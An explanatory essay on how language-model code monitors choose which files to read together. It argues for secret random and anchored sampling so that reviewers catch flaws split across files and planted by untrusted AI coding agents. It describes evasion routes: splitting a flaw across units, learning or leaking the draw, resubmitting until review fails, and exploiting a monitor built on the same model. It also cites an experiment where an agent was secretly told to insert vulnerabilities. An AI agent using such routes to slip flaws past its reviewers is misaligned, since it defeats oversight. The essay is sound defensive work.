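# Random and adversarial context selection for language-model code monitors

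## Why does it matter which files a reviewer sees together?

A code monitor, or reviewer, is a language model that reads code and flags anything that looks harmful. Software teams mostly use monitors on pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they join the shared codebase. The need has grown because AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for this job. The paper starts from the premise that we can't assume a code-writing system is correct or trustworthy, so something has to check its work for both accidental and deliberate flaws. A model reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

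An untrusted agent is an AI system that may put flaws in its code on purpose. Deliberate flaws are harder to catch because the agent can take the review into account when it writes the code.

A monitor seldom reads the whole codebase, partly because many codebases are too large. Each model can take in only a limited number of tokens, or fragments of words, at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that limit as 1 million tokens for a model released in September 2026, and Google's *Long context* equates 1 million tokens with about 50,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), so the model could read roughly 0.1% of it at once.

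Many codebases do fit, but having the model reread them for every pull request is expensive. At $8 per million input tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a company with 10,000 pull requests a week would pay $80,000 a week to have the model reread 50,000 lines for each one. Caching, where the provider stores text the model has already processed, cuts the price of the repeated part to $0.20 per million tokens. But a very long input can also make a flaw easier to overlook.

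Someone has to decide what the monitor reads. A unit is a piece of code, such as a file, a function or a single change, that the monitor gets whole or not at all. The window is the set of units in one review, and the context-selection policy is the rule for choosing them.

### A flaw divided between files

Suppose an online shop has one file that handles the order form and rejects any quantity below 1. Another file, in a distant part of the codebase, calculates invoices by multiplying quantity by price. It doesn't check the quantity because the form already does. A change then removes the check from the form. To a reviewer who sees only the form file, this looks like a small simplification, which is often fine because many programs check values later. A reviewer who sees only the invoice file finds correct arithmetic that hasn't changed. A reviewer who sees both files can easily tell that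 an order for -3 lamps would now produce a negative invoice, so the shop would owe the customer money.

This is a split flaw, one whose harm appears only when somebody reads two or more units together. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, give a strict version of the idea for flaws spread over several pull requests. Let S be the codebase with all m parts in place (m is at least 2), and let S₋ⱼ be the same codebase with part j left out. An executable test O returns 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The parts form a valid chain only if

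O(S) = 1, and O(S₋ⱼ) = 0 for every j from 1 to m.

The harm must also not appear until the last part arrives, and the program must keep working throughout, even with any one part missing. Without that last condition, a part could look necessary for the harm only because removing it breaks the program. The definition has the attacker plant every part. The shop example fits it loosely, since only the change to the form is new and someone honest may have written the invoice code years ago, but the reviewer faces the same difficulty in both cases.

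Real code contains the same arrangement. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) examines a small function, adapted from an AI-written project, that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are there. The function is safe if its callers guarantee that they are. A model that sees only the function may report a bug, but determining whether there is one requires reading the callers.

Split flaws also arise by accident. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, had two models from 2024 produce 336 pieces of code for tasks drawn from ten open-source projects, and found 67 places where the new code contradicted the rest of the project. Type checkers caught two, and the projects' tests and standard security scanners caught none. Eighteen of the 67 were mismatches between files, such as one file referring to a field by a name that the other file does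 not use. Today's models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a checker that looks at one file at a time still could not detect them.

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers label 1,505 valid review comments by the context each one required. Half (754) needed only the changed lines and their immediate surroundings, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 (about 15%) needed context beyond the file. In the survey behind *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 37.7% of reviewers reported difficulty judging the overall impact of a change that spans several files.

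### The usual ways of choosing context

The simplest policy shows the monitor the diff, meaning the lines a change adds and removes, perhaps with a little code around it. Trębacz and colleagues note that most earlier attempts at automated review worked this way, and that it is the fastest option but often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the diff by a fixed rule, adding the whole function that encloses the changed lines, or up to 50 lines around them if no function does. Whoever submits the change wrote most of what the monitor sees, so they hardly need to predict it.

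A second family of policies adds code that resembles the change. Zhang and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. BM25 counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, while embeddings turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. With either method, the monitor received the three best matches. Both scores depend only on the text, so an author with the same codebase and scoring method can compute the three matches in advance. Code can also rely on code it doesn't resemble, so the best matches for an order form are likely to be other forms rather than the code it relies on.

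Call and dependency links come closer to showing which code relies on which. For every name on a changed line, Sun and colleagues look up where the code defines it and every place that uses it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRGuard, a reviewer that first collects callers, callees, imports, code that reads or writes the same value, and similar functions that should have the same check. PRGuard collects this code by the same fixed rules for every pull request, so the defender can repeat the collection exactly, and so can a pull request's author who knows the rules. The model's judgments may still vary from run to run.

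The links also have gaps. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), the number of test cases varied between set-ups because the call graph, a map of which functions call which, had no callers or callees for some functions. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a code-writing task in which a similarity-based tool and a tool that followed imports both missed the one function that mattered. If the shop's form saves orders to a database and the invoice code reads them from there the next day, no call joins the two files, though PRGuard's search for shared values might still connect them. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) points out that existing graph-based systems each commit to one graph design and one retrieval policy. A system that always uses the same graph design will keep missing the links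 that design leaves out.

Some policies look at files that change together. Sun and colleagues search the other files in the same piece of work for code similar to the lines under review. This helped in everyday review of Go programs. At least one of the model's comments led to exactly the edit that the human developers finally made 21.8% of the time with no added context, and 25.6% of the time with the enclosing function and the co-changed code. Adding definitions and references brought no further gain. But whoever writes a change decides which files it touches, and the change in the shop example doesn't touch the invoice file.

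Under the most flexible policy, the monitor is an agent that chooses which files to open as it works. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a GPT-5 reviewer access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. An agent's path varies from run to run, so a code author can't predict it exactly. But the agent still tends to start from the change and follow the leads it finds there, and an author who can run a similar agent could learn which files it usually opens.

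Following leads can also make a reviewer miss issues. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an agent and with only the change to read. As an agent, it was right in 39.9% of its comments, compared with 8.7% when it saw only the change, but it found 10.1% of the known issues instead of 42.9%. They attribute this to "contextual tunnel vision". The models tested date from 2025 and their results varied considerably, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

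All of these policies select code that appears relevant to the change. That is a sensible use of a small context window when the author is honest, but it gives much less assurance against an author who knows how the policy measures relevance, because that author also knows which code the monitor will not see.

### A reviewer in daily use

Datadog, which sells monitoring software for cloud systems, runs a reviewer named BewAIre on its own pull requests. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, when Datadog had nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. The model reads each diff along with details such as the author and the type of repository, and classifies the change as benign or malicious. Accuracy fell on very large diffs, so the engineers made the system split them into chunks, preferably between files, and judge the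 chunks one after another. The pull request gets the most severe verdict of any chunk, so one malicious chunk gets the whole pull request classified as malicious.

This works well when the harm sits in one place. Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% on hundreds of pull requests, false alarms on 0.03% of benign changes, and detection of every malicious commit in their collection of known package compromises. But if two halves of a flaw fall into different chunks and each half looks benign, the rule for combining verdicts labels the whole pull request benign.

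*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes the newer version, which adds an agent that can open files, read the commit history and look up past contributions by the code's author. The agent runs only when a cheap first filter, which still reads the diff in chunks, finds something suspicious. For a typical software package of 5,000 tokens, the filter costs about $0.016 and the agent about $0.17, so sending one package in twenty to the agent keeps the average cost near $0.025 per package.

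On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, or from about 18 errors to one, and cut false alarms from 17 to none. Nearly all of the gain came from removing false alarms, because an agent that sees only what the filter flagged cannot recover what the filter missed. Doutre and colleagues therefore set the filter to flag changes more readily. In the shop example, the agent could easily find the invoice file, but only if the change to the order form had already looked suspicious by itself.

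### What the author controls and knows

Chen and colleagues set out a threat model that suits this problem, stating what each side can do. A pull request's author controls the changed code, the title and description, and everything else the request adds or modifies, including comments, documentation and tests. The author may claim in a comment that another file checks the quantity, or write a test that assumes it does, so the reviewer has to verify such claims against the code itself. The defender controls the review system and the repository as it stood before the change. The threat model covers outside contributors, stolen accounts and AI agents.

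When a flaw arrives in stages, part of it may already be in the repository, in an earlier change by the same author that passed review. The defender controls the repository in the sense that the author cannot alter that code again without another review, but the code may still be unsafe.

The remaining assumption is that the author can read the whole codebase and knows the full context-selection policy: how it picks units, how many fit in a window, how often reviews take place and which model does them. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Where the policy involves chance, the author does not know which windows are drawn for a given review. The defender draws them after the author submits the code and keeps the draw out of the author's reach.

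### Two chances to miss

For the monitor to catch a split flaw in one review, the parts have to be in the window, and the monitor has to notice what they do together. Write c for the co-visibility probability, the chance that all the parts fall into the same window, and r for the recognition rate, the chance that the monitor flags the flaw when they do. Then

detection probability in one review = c × r.

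If the parts appear in the same window one time in five, and the monitor detects the flaw in half of those windows, a single review catches it one time in ten.

The product c × r leaves out correct guesses from a partial view. If r′ is the chance of a flag when some part is missing, the full chance of a flag is c × r + (1 − c) × r′, so c × r is a lower bound. Of the issues that Zhang and colleagues labelled as needing wider context, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 38.6% without being shown any extra code. Some of those needed only the pull request's title and description, which every set-up supplied. All of them were ordinary review issues, with no author trying to get past the monitor. Against a careful author, it seems safer to count on the lower bound.

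Under a fixed policy, c is either 0 or 1 for any given flaw, because the form and the invoice file either share a window or they do not. An author who knows the policy can work out which before submitting anything. Where c is 0, a better monitor does not help, because its chance of recognizing the flaw is multiplied by zero.

Published scores rarely separate the effect of which files a monitor is given from how well it uses them. Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. It identified the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases where all the evidence was in the files the change touched, and in none of the 7 where some of it was elsewhere. Seven cases is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Because CodeRabbit does not disclose which files its model was given, nobody outside the company can tell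 whether the model lacked the other files or had them and missed the connection. If it lacked them, the fix is a different context-selection policy; if it had them, the fix is a better monitor or a less crowded context window.

Random co-sampling fills windows with randomly drawn units, which raises c above zero for every pair of files, including pairs with no visible link. A search model is a second model that proposes combinations of units to read together, with the aim of concentrating c on the combinations most likely to do harm. Repeated review in varied contexts gives the parts several chances to appear together, and gives the monitor another chance to detect a flaw that it missed when the surrounding code was different.

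## What does randomness protect if the author knows the policy?

The assumption that the author knows the whole context-selection policy comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers, one of which was that an army should be able to lose a copy of its cipher system to the enemy without trouble. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this rule more bluntly, saying that designers should assume "the enemy knows the system".

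Many people handle a system's design and replacing it is slow, while a key is small and easy to replace. A review policy has the same weakness as a cipher design. It sits in configuration files, engineers discuss it, the company may describe it on a blog, and an AI agent that works in the company's repositories may have read it. The draw can serve as the key, because it is a short list of units and the defender can easily make a new one for every review. It has to stay secret only until the author can no longer change the code under review, which is much less time than most keys need protection.

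### Committing to a rule in public

Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. In the security version, the leader is a defender who commits to a probability distribution over actions, called a mixed strategy. The follower is an attacker who knows the probabilities but not which action the defender will draw.

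Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, applied the model to inspections. Their example is a hospital that wants to catch employees who look at patients' records without a good reason, and that cannot afford to check every access. In the model there are n targets, the defender can audit one of them, and target i has probability pᵢ of being the one. The adversary attacks whichever target gives the highest value of

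pᵢ × (Aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × Uᵢ,

where Aᵢ is what the attack is worth to the adversary if the defender audits that target, Uᵢ is what it is worth if the defender does not, and x is a penalty that the defender also sets. The defender chooses the probabilities (and the penalty) knowing that the adversary will respond in this way. To find the best choice, the defender solves n separate problems, each of which assumes that a different target is the adversary's best option, and keeps the best of the n answers.

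Blocki and colleagues give several reasons for assuming that the adversary knows the probabilities. The adversary may learn them by watching the defender, or the defender may publish the audit algorithm. A defender who commits first does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides move at once. Committing first also makes the adversary's decision simple and therefore easier to predict. Finally, they apply Kerckhoffs's principle to audits, which, like ciphers, "should provide security despite being publicly known".

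The model applies to code review if a target is a pair of units and auditing it means putting both units in the same window. A window of two units audits one pair, just as the hospital checks one access, but a window of ten audits 45 pairs at once.

### A game with four units

Suppose the online shop has only four units: the order form, the invoice code, the login page and the search page. A window holds two units, and each submission gets one review. The author splits a flaw across two of the units, which gives six possible pairs. Assume for now that the monitor detects any flaw whose parts are both in the window.

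If the defender always shows the form with the invoice code, an author who knows this can use any of the other five pairs, and the detection probability is zero. Choosing a different fixed window only changes which five pairs the author can use undetected.

Now suppose the defender draws one of the six pairs at random, each with probability 1/6. The co-visibility probability is then 1/6 whichever pair the author uses, so knowing the policy doesn't help the author. No other policy does better against an author who knows it. The six probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/6 or less, and the author would use that pair. For example, if the defender suspected the form and the invoice code, drew that pair half the time and divided the other half equally among the other five, the author would use one of those five, and the co-visibility probability would be 1/10.

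If the author sees the draw before writing the code, the co-visibility probability is zero again. The defender's random procedure hasn't changed, but the author can now choose a pair that isn't in the window.

A chance of 1/6 is low, and it falls to 1/12 if the monitor recognizes only half of the flaws it could see. But the same chance applies to every pair, including those nobody thought to worry about. The calculation treats all flaws as equally harmful. If some would do much more damage than others, the defender should draw the pairs for those flaws more often.

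### Responding to the policy or to the draw

The same reasoning works for codebases and windows of any size. Write p(w) for the probability of drawing window w, and d(w, f) for the chance that the monitor flags flaw f when it reads w. An author who knows the policy but not the draw has to settle on one flaw and submit it to whatever window comes up. The detection probability is then

min over f of [ Σ p(w) × d(w, f) ], with the sum running over all windows.

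An author who sees the draw can choose a different flaw for each window, and the detection probability becomes

Σ p(w) × [ min over f of d(w, f) ].

This second quantity is an average of worst cases, one for each window, so it can't be higher than the worst case of the best single window. A defender whose draws leak therefore does no better than one who announces the best fixed window. In the four-unit game, every window misses some pair, so each worst case is zero and so is the average.

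Computer scientists make the same distinction when they analyze randomized algorithms. Randomness can help a great deal against an "oblivious" adversary, which knows the algorithm's code but not its random results. It does not help at all against an "adaptive offline" adversary, which also knows what the random number generator will produce.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study a defender who places sensors on a network and an attacker who chooses a route through it. In their first example, with two routes and one perfect sensor, the attacker prefers whichever route has no sensor, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. For games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss (zero-sum games, up to a change of scale), they prove that the defender does equally well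 whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities the defender uses to choose a placement, and never does better when the attacker sees the actual placement.

A defender would be unwise to rely on a complicated distribution being too hard to plan against. Lin and colleagues show that finding the attacker's exact best response to a hidden draw is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. When the attacker sees the placement, an ordinary shortest-path calculation is enough. But even with a hidden draw, a quick approximate method found the best response in 992 of 1,000 small test cases.

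### What a partial leak costs

A draw can also be partly secret, so that the author learns something about the window but not everything. Alon, Emek and colleagues model this in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* with an adversary who learns the answers to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about the action the other player has drawn.

In the four-unit game, an author who learns whether the order form is in the window can always choose a pair with zero co-visibility probability. If the form is in the window, there is room for only one other unit, so the window can't contain any pair made from the remaining three. If the form isn't in the window, the window can't contain any pair that includes it. Finding one pair that isn't in the window takes much less information than learning the whole window. In a codebase of 100 units with ten in the window, an author who asks about any one unit will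 learn nine times out of ten that it is outside the window, which rules out every pair that includes it.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, show that how much the defender loses depends on how it mixes actions. In their example, two guards protect four targets. Without leaks, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, for an expected payoff of 0. Then they let the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard.

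| How the defender assigns the guards | Expected payoff after the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | −4/3 |
| The same guard time, spread over all six pairs of targets | −8/9 |
| One guard always at target 1, the other moving among the rest | −1/3 |

The first plan does badly because a look at target 1 reveals where both guards are. The last plan is the best possible, and it works because the attacker already knows what a look at target 1 will show. A code reviewer can copy this plan by always including the unit that the author has just changed, which the author would expect to be in the window anyway.

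Usually the defender doesn't know which fact will leak. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing, among all the plans that give each target the same coverage, the most unpredictable one, as measured by entropy. In their simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, a leak from a single target caused large losses. The plan optimized for such a leak lost about half as much as the standard method, which rotates among at most n + 1 combinations of guarded targets, where n is the number of targets. When any target might leak, the high-entropy plan came close to the best one and was much faster to compute. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) also recommends maximizing entropy.

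In a codebase of seven units with windows of three, one policy draws from a list of seven windows, arranged so that each pair of units appears in exactly one of them. Another draws from all 35 possible windows. Both give every pair a co-visibility probability of 1/7. This changes if the author learns whether one particular unit is in the window. The unit is absent with probability 4/7, and both policies then miss every pair that includes it. When it is present, the short list leaves only three possible windows, and some pairs appear in none of them. The full set leaves 15, and every pair appears in at least one. If the author picks the least visible pair in each case, the overall co-visibility probability is therefore zero for the short list and 3/7 × 1/15 = 1/35 for the full set. Drawing from every possible window is better, but the leak still removes four-fifths of the protection, so keeping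 the draw secret matters more than drawing from a larger set of windows.

### Protecting the draw

The defender should draw the windows only after the author submits a final version. Version-control systems make this easy because each saved version has its own identifier. The defender can treat any later edit as a new submission that needs a new draw.

The seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, has to be unpredictable. If the program computes the seed from the pull request number or the version identifier, anyone who knows the policy can compute the windows too, so the policy is effectively fixed. A seed taken from the clock is nearly as bad. If the clock counts seconds, an author who can guess the minute of the review has only 60 possible windows to consider, out of about 17 trillion ways to choose ten units from 100. On average, about 58% of all pairs of units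 would appear in none of those 60 windows. A cryptographic random number generator with a long secret seed avoids this problem. The policy may still work if a small part of the randomness leaks. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyzes repeated games in which some fraction of a player's random bits leaks to the opponent, and proves that the player can do as well without knowing which bits leaked as by knowing and discarding them.

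Each submission should also get a fresh draw of windows. If the same windows stayed in use for a month, the author could gradually work out from the verdicts which units the monitor reads together.

But fresh draws can help an attacker who is able to retry. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly, needs to succeed only once and loses nothing by failing. If a randomized classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. They call this the "Nag Factor". A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer every time. They tested the effect on an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. As the number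 of tries grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise, even with the 100 copies used in the original design.

The same arithmetic applies to code. If a review catches a flaw 90% of the time and the author can resubmit it freely, the flaw has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Rerunning the earlier windows on each resubmission and adding new ones is better than freezing the draw, which would keep some pairs out of view permanently. Pairs that were once in view stay in view, and the rest get another chance. A flag should also stand until a person clears it. Each retry then takes more work to review, which is a reason to limit how many the system allows. The attacker whom Lucas and colleagues describe can try again with little effort and no risk, and a company that investigates flagged changes can alter both conditions.

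Lucas and colleagues also doubt that randomness protects these systems. They attacked three randomized defences for image classifiers, both with the random numbers fixed and with them varying. Two were about as robust with fixed numbers as with varying ones. The third, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a second model, kept 67% accuracy under attack with a single noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two and 88% when fully random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a similar test, in which evaluators fix the randomness, check that attacks now succeed, and then bring the randomness back gradually to see whether attacks succeed less often.

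Random windows pass this test in the four-unit game, where a fixed window that the author knows catches nothing and a random one catches 1/6 of attacks. The image defences gained less from randomness because they process the whole image every time, whereas a window leaves out most of the codebase. A defender who can show every pair of units together therefore doesn't need randomness. In the four-unit game that takes six windows, and knowing them doesn't help the author.

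Review comments can also reveal the draw. This is a risk while the same draw is still in use, but past windows don't help an author predict an independent new draw. If a monitor reads five windows and posts its comments after each one, the author may learn part of the draw in time to edit the code. The defender can hold all comments until the last window is finished. To be useful, the comments must name the code involved in a problem, but they don't have to list everything else the monitor read. Processing times, bills and file-access logs can also reveal what the monitor read, which matters more when the author is an AI agent running on the company's own servers.

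### Can anyone repeat a random review?

Engineers have good reasons to want the same input every time. Mercury's *Beyond agentic security scanning* (2026) describes how the financial technology company moved away from letting an agent choose which files to read. In earlier tests, the agent might read a helper function in one run and miss it in the next. When the results changed, the engineers couldn't tell whether they had improved the prompt or the agent had read different code.

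So they took the choice away from the model. For each of more than 1,200 routes (the addresses at which the company's software accepts users' requests), a program used the compiler's records to collect the functions that the route could reach into one file, typically of about 18,600 tokens. The model then answered one question about each file, which was whether a user could get at someone else's data by changing an identifier in the request. The full scan cost $178.90 with GPT-5 and flagged 13.6% of the routes. About half of those had real security problems or code that the engineers were happy to change. With fixed files, they could also rebuild a file from an old, vulnerable version of the code and check whether a new prompt found the bug.

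A random policy can offer most of this if the defender keeps a record. The defender can reproduce the windows from the seed, the version of the codebase, the order in which the program listed the units and the version of the program itself. Storing the windows directly is simpler and takes little space. Engineers can then compare two prompts by running both on the same recorded windows. The model's answers may still vary, as they may with Mercury's files. If outsiders need to trust the process, the defender can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before the review and the seed itself afterwards, which proves that nobody picked the windows by hand.

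Mercury also argues for completeness, and the record doesn't answer that argument. A model that sees data flow into a database but not the function that checks permissions may report a bug that doesn't exist. Mercury's files include nearly all the code reachable from the route, except for logging and similar code removed to save space. A random window may leave out that function, so Mercury's method is probably better for honest mistakes along a single route. But each file follows only one route. The shop's order form and the invoice job that runs the next day would be in different files, and an author who knew the method would know that. The two methods can be used together, with random windows covering the pairs that the route files separate.

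### Would a secret policy be safer?

Suppose the defender in the four-unit game goes back to one fixed window but keeps it secret. An author with no information has to guess, and a random guess lands on the window one time in six, which is the same detection rate as the published random draw. If the author learns which window it is, the rate drops to zero, and the defender may not notice.

In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) asked what a defender should do when it is unclear whether the attacker can observe the policy. If the attacker can't, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. They proved that the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that minimize the most an attacker can gain. They also proved that any strategy that is optimal when the attacker can observe the policy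 is an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't, as long as a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Under this condition, a defender who plans for an attacker who knows the policy also responds well to one who doesn't.

Windows of three or more units violate the condition. A window with the form, the invoice code and the login page covers three pairs, and no window covers only two of them. However, the different solutions coincide in every zero-sum game, even when the condition fails, and treating the author's gain as the company's loss seems a fair approximation for deliberate flaws. Outside zero-sum games, Korzhyk and colleagues found very few exceptions in simulations with one attack at a time, but many when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as an author can by planting several flaws in one submission.

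Publishing the policy can even help when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which a player earns 1 if both sides move at once. The player can earn up to 2.5 by publicly committing to a coin flip between two actions, because the commitment changes what the other side wants to do.

Some secrets do add protection. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a police station that has one patrol on some days and two on others, and three districts to protect. On a two-patrol day, the station's expected loss is 1.5 if it shows both patrols, and zero if it disguises one so that the attacker can't tell which kind of day it is. They prove that in zero-sum games such concealment never leaves the defender worse off than full disclosure. In other games it can, and when they changed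 the example so that the police gained more from an arrest in the third district, showing both patrols became the better choice.

A code reviewer could do something similar by varying the number of windows they read. In the four-unit game, suppose the defender reads one window on half of all days and two different windows on the other half. An author who knows the schedule can wait for a one-window day and face a co-visibility probability of 1/6. If the defender instead decides by a secret coin flip after each submission, the author faces the average of 1/6 and 2/6, which is 1/4. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defender can publish the rule and keep only the result of each flip secret.

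### An author who can predict the monitor

The detection probability depends on the recognition rate as well as on which units share a window, and a secret draw does much less to protect the recognition rate. If the author and the monitor are built on the same model, the author may be able to tell which flaws the monitor would overlook even when all the parts share a window. A defender who has measured an average recognition rate of 50% might expect a detection probability of 1/12 in the four-unit game, but for a flaw that the monitor recognizes only 2% of the time, the probability is 1/300.

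The random draw helps a little, because the author doesn't know what other code will be in the window and so can't test their code in the exact context the monitor will see. The benefit depends on how much the surrounding code changes the monitor's judgement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns defenders against relying on the number of random possibilities, because an input that works against a moderate number of them will often work against the rest. Even trillions of possible windows give little protection if the monitor would overlook the flaw in nearly all of them.

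A more direct remedy is to use a monitor built on a different model, although different models may share some blind spots. Before relying on a recognition rate, the defender can also make the test harder by using only known flaws that the author's model missed in review, and measuring how many of them the monitor catches.

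## How often does random sampling bring the parts together?

In the four-unit shop, a random window of two units contains any given pair one time in six. Real repositories are much bigger. Suppose a repository has n units, a window holds m of them, and a flaw has k parts in k different units. If the defender makes every possible window equally likely, the co-visibility probability is

c = C(m, k) / C(n, k),

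where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The repository contains C(n, k) groups of k units, the window contains C(m, k) of them, and the draw favours none. Multiplied out, c equals m/n × (m − 1)/(n − 1) × …, with one factor for each part. Each factor is the chance that the next part is in the window, given that the earlier parts are.

A random window of 50 files from a 1,000-file repository has about 100,000 tokens if each file has about 2,000, which is well within the limits of current models. The probability that the window contains both parts of a flaw split across two files is 50/1,000 × 49/999, or about one in 408. If c is this probability, the chance that at least one of s independent windows contains both parts is 1 − (1 − c)^s.

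| Parts of the flaw | Chance per random window | Windows needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.245% | 283 |
| 3 | 0.0118% | about 5,900 |
| 4 | 0.00056% | about 125,000 |

Each extra part divides the chance by roughly 20, because the window holds a twentieth of the files. Even the 283 windows for a two-part flaw amount to reading the whole repository 14 times. These are the chances of having all the parts in the same window, and the monitor still has to recognize the flaw.

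Accidental flaws probably have few parts. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. These parameters are inputs or settings rather than files, so the finding applies only loosely here. Someone who plants a flaw can choose how many parts it has, but each extra part makes it harder to build.

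The formula assumes that the parts are in different units. Two parts in the same file appear together whenever that file does, which is 5% of the time. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) similarly notes that when one player hides several objects in boxes and another looks for them, the hider never gains by putting two objects in one box.

The defender can do slightly better than independent draws by shuffling all 1,000 files and dealing them into 20 windows of 50. Any two files then land in the same window with probability 49/999, or 4.9%, compared with 4.8% for 20 independent windows. The monitor also reads every file exactly once, so a flaw contained in a single file is certain to appear in one of the windows.

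### Could a cleverer draw do better?

For a single window, no policy guarantees a higher chance of bringing the parts together than the uniform draw. Take any policy for drawing a window of m units, and let q(g) be the chance that the window contains a particular group g of k units. Every window contains exactly C(m, k) such groups, so the values of q(g) must add up to C(m, k). There are C(n, k) groups, so the average of q(g) is C(m, k)/C(n, k), which is c. The smallest value can't be larger than the average, so an author who knows the policy can always find a group with a chance of c or less. The uniform draw gives every group a chance of exactly c, so its guarantee is the best possible.

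*Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) describes a related game in which a hider places objects in boxes and a searcher opens the boxes one at a time until all the objects are found. When every box takes the same effort to open and holds at most one object, both players do best by choosing boxes uniformly at random.

By the same averaging argument, s windows can't guarantee a chance above s × c. For 283 windows that limit is 69%, but independent draws reach only 50% because some pairs come up more than once while others never do. A defender can make up part of the difference by planning the windows as a set.

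### Keeping the changed file in view

Most reviews happen because someone changed a file, and the defender knows which one. Anchored sampling keeps that file in every window and varies only the other 49. If the changed file contains one part of a two-part flaw, each window has a 49/999 (4.9%) chance of including the other part. This is 20 times the chance without an anchor, and 14 independent windows are enough for an even chance of getting both parts in the same window at least once.

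Dividing the other 999 files into groups of 49 is better still. This takes 21 windows, and one of them must show the second part together with the first, whereas 21 independent draws would have a 65% chance of doing so. The monitor reads little more than the equivalent of the whole repository once.

The 21 windows together cover every file, so knowing them doesn't help the author hide a flaw with one part in the changed file and one elsewhere. The defender should still assign files to windows at random each time. If a flaw has two parts outside the changed file, an author who knows a fixed arrangement can keep them in separate windows. A new random arrangement puts them in the same window about 4.8% of the time, without using more windows. Guaranteeing that they share a window would take at least 429 windows.

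Anchoring gives up less coverage than it seems to. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the harm appears only when the last part arrives, so the change that completes a flaw always contains one of its parts. A defender who reviews every change this way will have both parts of any two-part flaw in view when it becomes dangerous. This fails if the last part arrives by another route, such as a setting edited directly on a live server. Anchoring also doesn't help with flaws that were in the repository before the reviews began, or that the monitor saw and failed to recognize. Occasional windows without an anchor give the monitor a chance to find those.

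A change that touches many files leaves less room in the window for other files. If a change touches ten files and every window includes all ten, 40 places remain for the other 990 files, and covering them all takes 25 windows. With 30 changed files it takes 49 windows, and with 50 there is no room for anything else. Whoever submits the change decides how many files it touches, so the defender needs either a limit on the size of a change or a budget that grows with that size.

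No published experiment appears to have tested random co-sampling, with or without an anchor, against an author who knows the policy. The nearest is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate patches for each of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. With probability one half, the agent received a secret instruction to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored every patch. Each copy saw the patch and four Python files drawn at random from the repository, so this is a form of anchored sampling.

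The system chose a patch by weighing its thoroughness against how far its scores differed from those of a minimal, safe patch. After each task, it adjusted the weights based on whether it had accepted a vulnerability. With a target of 5%, it accepted a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when it always took the most thorough patch. However, the accepted patches solved only 14.3% of the issues, instead of 29.0%.

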